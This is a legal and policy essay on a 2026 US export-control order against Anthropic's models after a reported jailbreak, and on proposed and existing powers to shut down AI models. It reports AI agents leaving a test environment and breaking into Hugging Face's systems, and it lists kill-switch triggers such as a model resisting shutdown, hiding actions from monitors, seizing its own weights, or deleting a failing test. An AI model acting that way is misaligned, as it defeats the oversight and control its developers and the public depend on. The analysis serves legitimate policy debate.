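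Anthropic would therefore have had to know the nationality of every user, including every employee of its business customers, and it had no reliable way to check this in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer in Seattle needed a licence just as much as one in Toronto. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it.

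The worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's way of complying, not something Lutnick had ordered. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets one program use another.) He reasoned that the letter restricted exports, and that using a model through a website or an API is not an export. If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving ordinary users, but it would have had to decide within hours to rely on that reading, and risk criminal penalties if the reading was wrong.

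### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. President Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. Later talks went better. Fortune (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, who said the restrictions would end once the company had dealt with their security concerns.

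On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved, including large companies and government agencies. Because the approval covered whole organisations, nobody had to check each employee's nationality. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

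Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, and the large cloud platforms were to follow. Mythos 5 went back to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. So some foreign organisations that might have expected Mythos 5 in June were still waiting after the controls ended.

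Fable's return required a new classifier, trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

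Anthropic also published four commitments:

- For models that push forward capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to both the models and their safeguards.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

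The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. It is hard to tell which commitments were conditions for dropping it, because Anthropic describes the list as a mix of work it was already doing and new proposals.

Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June set up voluntary government testing of new models before release and deliberately avoided licensing.

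### The two powers that Lutnick cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department its power over exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS usually controls a product by adding it to a public list. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced AI models to this list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, and it has not enforced it.

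BIS can bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, and the requirement applies immediately, without public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about named customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign customer.

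Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is section 744.22(b) of the EAR (15 CFR 744.22), which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis. But the government used a rule about a few countries to require a licence for every country. It could answer that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from Norway. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to any online service, and if it were enough to justify a worldwide requirement, the rule's list of countries would have little effect.

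The other provision is 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it does not depend on a particular enemy. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

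Neither provision settles whether an AI model is something export law controls. ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified that item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the model's weights the cleanest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights would reach Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. He warns that it could also lock out some of the researchers best placed to fix the jailbreak.

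### Does answering a prompt export anything?

When a user in France asks Fable a question, the user receives only text. The weights, source code and design stay with Anthropic. For the order to cover this exchange, the Commerce Department has to show that Anthropic exported more than that text.

For foreign nationals inside the United States, the legal test is whether the company "released" technology or source code to them. The department has read "released" narrowly. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model.

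The department's position on cloud computing helps its case even less. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software on someone else's computer is not an export if the provider does not hand over technology or source code. The opinions are still on its website, and the industry has built its practice around them. BIS can change its interpretation, and it wrote none of the three opinions with frontier AI in mind, but Lutnick's letter did not acknowledge any change.

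The law's treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. Giving controlled source code to a foreign national in the United States is a deemed export, but the EAR expressly exclude object code. The exclusion applies even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. The Harvard Law Review argues that if handing over a complete working program is not a release, using one to answer questions should not be either. This comparison is less useful for users abroad, because deemed exports only concern people inside the country.

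The government's best reply is distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. The copy can acquire some of the original's abilities without anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of doing this, so it could hardly deny the danger. But distillation, like reconstructing source code, takes a great deal of work, and the mere possibility of it has not counted as a release. Because distillation also depends on volume, the argument might justify limits on accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but it does little to justify cutting off a person who asks ten a day.

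Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat the models' answers as the controlled technology. Equipment and software for cyberattacks can be subject to the EAR. If information necessary to develop or use them counts as technology, an answer explaining how to build an attack tool might count too. There would be no dispute about "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items they would help to build. Most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to justify a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that Fable's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. On this theory, the legality of the order depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

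Anthropic might also have invoked an exception in section 734.7 of the EAR for software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review finds this plausible, but it fits poorly with the main argument. If users never receive the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic has published it.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI later told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view is more convincing when the order is applied to ordinary users. The order was easier to defend for foreign employees with access to the weights, and they were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

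### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort when it refused.

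In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable had also written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic also gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

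These tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, since someone else might have used the same technique to get more out of Fable than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic also ran the tests while it was under investigation, and officials have not published comparable results of their own. Anthropic has some outside support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Many said they use other models for this kind of work every day.

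Several other facts rest on one side's word or on unnamed sources.

| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to fix the problem? | It refused to pause or repair the model | It had no earlier warning of a national-security threat, then 90 minutes | Records of the calls on 11 and 12 June |
| Had the government cleared Fable for release? | No public confirmation | A person close to the company told Reuters that officials tested Fable and approved it | The approval, if it exists in writing |
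| Had a China-linked group used Mythos? | One unnamed source gave this as a reason for the order | The White House never raised it | The group's name and the evidence |
| Were Fable's original safeguards weak? | Yes, on 12 June | CAISI tested the old and new versions and found them extraordinarily strong | CAISI's own report |

The answer about China may be narrower than it sounds, because even if the White House did not mention the matter in June, Anthropic probably knew that officials were worried about who had Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, some weeks before the order, the government had asked the company to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and that Anthropic quickly did so. News reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denies any link with China.

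The last row is the most awkward for the government. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that its Secretary had treated as inadequate.

Officials also gave reasons that a better classifier could not address. On the day of the order, an administration official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official thought this might happen within weeks, but nobody has said publicly whether it did.

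Anthropic and the government could agree on all the facts and still disagree about policy. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what attackers can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. A government that took the second could reply that it cannot take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that the capability is new may mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. It is therefore hard to believe that officials were applying the second approach consistently.

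### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June.

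They also asked about procedure, because they read 50 USC 4817(b)(2)(B) as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before the department can identify something as an emerging technology subject to control. A private letter sent a day after Jassy's call left little opportunity for either.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement.

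That answer covers "is informed" letters in general and may be enough for section 744.22. It does not settle the members' question, because Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology power, which they say has its own procedure. The government could argue that interim controls exist so that it can act before completing the full process. In that case, one would expect the full process to follow, but the department lifted the controls instead.

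Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that CAISI, not his bureau, carries out such assessments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

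### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Part of its development team works in Canada, so the licence requirement applied to the team directly. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not catch up with competitors if it fell behind during a suspension.

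Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond ECRA and other statutes. It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. When asked about the suit, Anthropic said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

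*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its case after the government withdrew the order. No judge had ruled on whether hosted access is an export. Another dispute could easily end without a ruling, because a developer negotiating for its product's return has good reason not to sue the officials it is negotiating with, and a customer has little left to sue about once the product is back.

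### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would fill the largest gap in the government's legal case by amending ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, five months before the order, but it had not become law by the end of June.

Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that the department lacked the power to issue it, since Congress would otherwise have little need to grant that power. The argument is fair but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote does not change what the existing statute means. The advisory opinions on cloud computing are stronger evidence, because in them the department itself said what its rules covered.

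The bill would leave some objections unanswered. The department would still have to show that the model is an item subject to its rules and have a basis for restricting users in friendly countries. A power over remote access also does not establish how serious a jailbreak must be before officials use that power.

### Using the tool again

Officials have kept open the option of using export controls again. In July, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward if it was unwilling. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignores the June executive order, and that the industry now understands this. Because Kessler is in charge of export controls, his answer makes the voluntary testing scheme look less voluntary.

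On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it regarded the arrangement as a short-term step. No public export-control letter required it. Anthropic had just lost its two newest products in one evening, but it is impossible to know whether this made OpenAI more willing to agree.

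The department could use its powers more predictably. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry on the public control list, in category 0Y521, which is for items the list does not yet cover. BIS could use it to set technical thresholds for all developers, who would then know in advance which kinds of model would cause concern. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. Kessler expects more rules on releasing frontier models, though he also told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

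A second letter might not work as well as the first. It would have little effect on an open-weight model whose copies were already abroad. It would work quickly against a hosted model, but only if the developer again treated access as an export. A company with good lawyers and more willingness to take risks could apply for licences for its foreign engineers, keep the model available to everyone else and wait for the government to take it to court. The government would then have to defend its reading of "export" before a judge while the model was still running.

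## Which laws give, or would give, officials an express power to stop a model?

The European Commission can already demand that the developer of a general-purpose AI model take it off the EU market. No American or British official has an equivalent power written for AI models, which is why the US Commerce Department used export law in June 2026. Members of Congress, California's governor and some British MPs have proposed new powers. The American proposals differ most over whether officials could stop a model before something has gone wrong.

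### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind Claude and ChatGPT. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate a model, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI products.

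The AI Act's power to stop a model is in Article 93, under which the Commission may request a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). Elsewhere the Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing further supply, and recalling it as getting back or disabling what users already have. A provider can do both with a hosted model by closing access, but with an open-weight model it can only stop offering new downloads.

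Article 93 puts fewer conditions on withdrawing a model, the harshest measure, than on asking its provider to reduce a risk. Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm across the EU. The clause on withdrawal does not expressly require an evaluation. Every measure must still be "necessary and appropriate", and EU courts expect officials to act proportionately, so the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal if it had gathered no evidence.

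Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with its request, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so a company willing to risk the fine could keep its model running for some time.

The usual first step is a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are not good enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how these evaluations work. Evaluators can ask for the source code, the weights and access to the machines that host the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider turn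 off logs that would reveal what they were testing. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give the provider access to the Commission's file, while protecting business secrets.

That process could take months. In an emergency, Article 5(3) of the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find that the provider appears, on a first look, to have broken the Act (a prima facie finding of infringement), so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule. The regulation sets no maximum length for an interim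 measure and does not expressly require a hearing first.

A provider could argue that Article 5(3) is itself unlawful. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and an emergency ban on a model is arguably much more than a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to have a model withdrawn, so the regulation only speeds up something the Act permits. The provider would stress that Article 93 provides for requests, not the orders allowed under Article 5(3). It could challenge an order in the EU's General Court, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

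So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

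Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the summer's incidents the rules' first test. The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Such proceedings could lead to a fine, but nobody has reported any plan to take a model off the market.

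An EU withdrawal would be easier to carry out than the June order on Anthropic. The Act applies to the EU market, so a developer would need to know roughly where its customers are, which internet addresses and billing details indicate fairly well. Lutnick's letter depended on each user's nationality, which Anthropic could not check. But a model withdrawn in the EU would keep running everywhere else.

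### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to maintain the means to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A young company releasing its first powerful model would therefore not be covered until at least the next calendar year. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, could correct this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every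 year after that. Operators that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down completely. CISA would also have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether to require graduated measures, from slowing the model down to moving the work that depends on it to a backup system.

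The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model, or anyone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
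- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario", and its examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission.

These thresholds are uneven. The second might not cover a model that causes $90 million of accidental damage, while the third would cover one that hides a single harmless action from a monitor. The fourth requires no harm, and its wording could cover ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a failing test when its user wanted working code.

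The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and the model's activity records, tell users, as far as it can, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then check compliance, by an audit or an inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restore the model if the order turns out to be a mistake.

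A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't forbid that court from pausing an order while it considers the case.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that just met the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine would be more than fourteen times its daily income from the model. A company earning a hundred times as much might decide to pay, since the maximum would be about a seventh of its daily income. The department could fine a company only after giving it notice and a hearing, so in an urgent case the Attorney General would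 probably ask a district court to enforce the order.

The bill is not law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected as their caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it isn't passed by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

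### California's proposal

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents, he asked state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed on 16 November.

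A California proposal would let state officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. After each order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

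The developer would get the first chance to act. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain its system. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a detailed account in an Emirati newspaper, says it would also apply when the company is unable to do so.

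Companies would have to plan for this with their cloud providers. The plans would cover stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, and independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The US bill does not include stopping training among its required capabilities, but the Secretary could still order it because the bill's list of possible actions is not exhaustive. Al Bayan also reports that California's agencies concede that it would be hard to disable a model already running on independent outside servers.

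A separate recommendation would let the state cap the use of AI to design new AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which reprints the governor's announcement, explains that the concern is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would work more like research regulation than an emergency stop, since officials could set it before any particular model had become dangerous.

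None of these recommendations has legal force, and California has no such shutdown power today. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law. For now the state has to go to court. The week Newsom presented the report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents.

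Congress could also restrict state action through the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It is unclear whether an emergency shutdown falls under any of those subjects, but several of the duties that would make a shutdown workable do. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since described a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but she has not published its text.

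### The British amendment

Some British MPs have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers close data centres in an AI emergency. Ministers would not need the developer's help, and if they knew where a dangerous system was running, they could act before anyone had worked out whose it was. But closing a data centre would also cut off every other customer in the building, and it would not stop a model that British people use but that runs abroad. The amendment would have legal effect only if Parliament added it to the bill and the bill became law.

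### How the powers compare

The EU has two rows below because an ordinary request and an urgent order have different conditions.

| Power | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Measures | Review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request, Article 93 (in force) | Action is necessary and appropriate | An evaluation, but only for risk-reduction measures | European Commission | Reduce the risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | EU courts | No limit stated |
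| EU interim order (in force) | Urgent risk of serious damage | Apparent breach of the AI Act | European Commission | Any suitable measure, including keeping the model off the market | EU courts | No limit stated |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | The Secretary's determination; no standard of proof | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consultation | Anything proportionate, up to full shutdown | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | No limit stated |
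| California (recommendation) | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of human control | Compelling evidence | State officials | The least restrictive that works | Court challenge and temporary injunction | Until the imminent danger passes |

### Would any of them have covered the Hugging Face incident?

Lieu and Moran cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for their bill, but the bill probably would not have covered it. The published text has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its drafters probably did not have the case in mind. All four kinds of covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

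That conclusion is premature because the agents left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production servers, and they were not a simulation. On this reading, the agents' actions outside the isolated environment were not part of the test.

OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to a controlled environment. If "testing" means the activity, the attack was part of it, because the evaluation was still running and the agents were still trying to do well in it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the incident as having "occurred during an internal evaluation".

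The government has the better argument. The exclusion presumably exists so that developers can look for bad behaviour without risking a shutdown whenever they find it, and that reason no longer applies once the behaviour harms someone who never agreed to take part in the test. A court would also tend to read "other structured testing" to mean tests similar to red-teaming, which the bill describes as controlled. A company facing a shutdown would still invoke the exclusion, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a model affects systems outside the test.

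OpenAI had also never released the model responsible for most of the attack. The bill could still allow an order about an internal model like this one, because OpenAI could fall under the bill through its commercial models. The third-party and revenue tests apply to the company, and only the $100 million computing test applies to the model involved in an incident. The text is therefore more favourable to the government than Broadband Breakfast suggests. That publication treats the lack of a release as a further obstacle, because the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to third parties.

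If the Secretary overcame both objections, the attack would fit the loss-of-control definition well, since nobody at OpenAI intended it. An order would still have come too late to achieve much, because OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it then stopped the evaluation runs itself.

California's power would have had the same timing problem. Officials might have found a serious risk of loss of control while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face's systems, but only if they had known about the break-in. After 20 July the developer was cooperating and the immediate danger was over, so there would have been no basis for an order. The preparation that California wants might have helped more, because a tested plan for disabling autonomous agents could have led somebody to stop the runs after the alert in June.

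*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers in Europe disagree about whether the AI Act covers the case at all. The Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around this exemption by treating the incident as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That might support a fine, but it would be a poor basis for halting the model, because the Commission cannot usefully withdraw a model that was never on the market. The Commission could more easily act against GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the incident, if OpenAI had supplied it to anyone in the EU by then.

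The British amendment would have been relevant only if the agents had been running in a British data centre.

### Waiting for an incident or acting on a danger

The US bill requires that an incident "has occurred". Officials and judges can therefore argue over a definite question of fact, such as whether a model obtained its own weights. The requirement also makes it harder to shut down a company based on a worrying forecast.

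Such a trigger would not have covered the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to keep the models from the public, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), but his own bill would not have given officials a better tool. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, but nobody had died, there was no sign of $100 million in damage and the model had not escaped anyone's control. A Secretary of Homeland Security who fully accepted the government's case would still have had to wait for an attack or use export law again.

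Theft leaves a similar gap. If criminals stole a model's weights, there would be no covered incident until their copy did something that met one of the four definitions. At that point, the only company the Secretary could give orders to would be the one the weights were stolen from.

The gap is smaller for loss of control. A model that gets hold of its weights or disables a monitor triggers the bill even if it has harmed nobody. In these cases the words "has occurred" let officials act quite early, possibly earlier than California could, since California would also need compelling evidence that the danger was serious.

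The FRONTIER Act is closer to California's approach. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This covers a jailbreak or theft that has not yet led to an attack. Such a risk is hard to prove because officials have to predict what attackers will do with a capability. In June the government and Anthropic could not even agree on whether the capability at issue was new. Amazon's report of minor, already known vulnerabilities would probably not have met California's standard of compelling evidence.

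The choice of trigger also affects how an order ends. California's officials would have to lift an order once the imminent danger passed. Under the US bill, the ground for an order is that an incident has occurred, which would still be true after the company had completely repaired its model. The company could argue that a continuing shutdown was no longer proportionate to the "immediacy" of the incident, but by then its 48 hours to petition the Secretary would probably be over, and perhaps its 60 days to go to court as well. An automatic expiry date, with renewal only on fresh evidence, would fix this fairly easily.

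### Vague triggers and the danger of abuse

Supporters of the US bill say it fills two gaps. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that backs the bill, told Roll Call that "no law guarantees" that leading companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Lieu says the government also needs "clear authority and process" to order a shutdown. He has a good case after June, when a private letter under export law led to a worldwide shutdown and lawyers could not agree on what the letter prohibited. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that month that the AI industry had an accelerator but no brake.

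The doubts are mostly about who would hold the power. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, a collection of comments from lawyers and business people, Ryoji Morii warns that a concentrated shutdown power invites political and commercial abuse, while one shared among too many people is useless in an emergency. Mike Litvinenko supports a kill switch but wants it held by a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. These general opinions do not address the bill's text, but they are reasonable criteria for judging it. The bill gives the power to a cabinet secretary acting through a technical agency and provides for court review, but it sets no standard of evidence.

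That omission matters more because the definitions are so broad. Millions of people use a leading model every day, and in at least one of their conversations the model will have pursued a goal that nobody intended. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could look for such a conversation and use it to justify an order. The proportionality requirement would make it hard to justify a full shutdown over something trivial, but a lesser order, such as slowing the service for a week, could still help a rival considerably.

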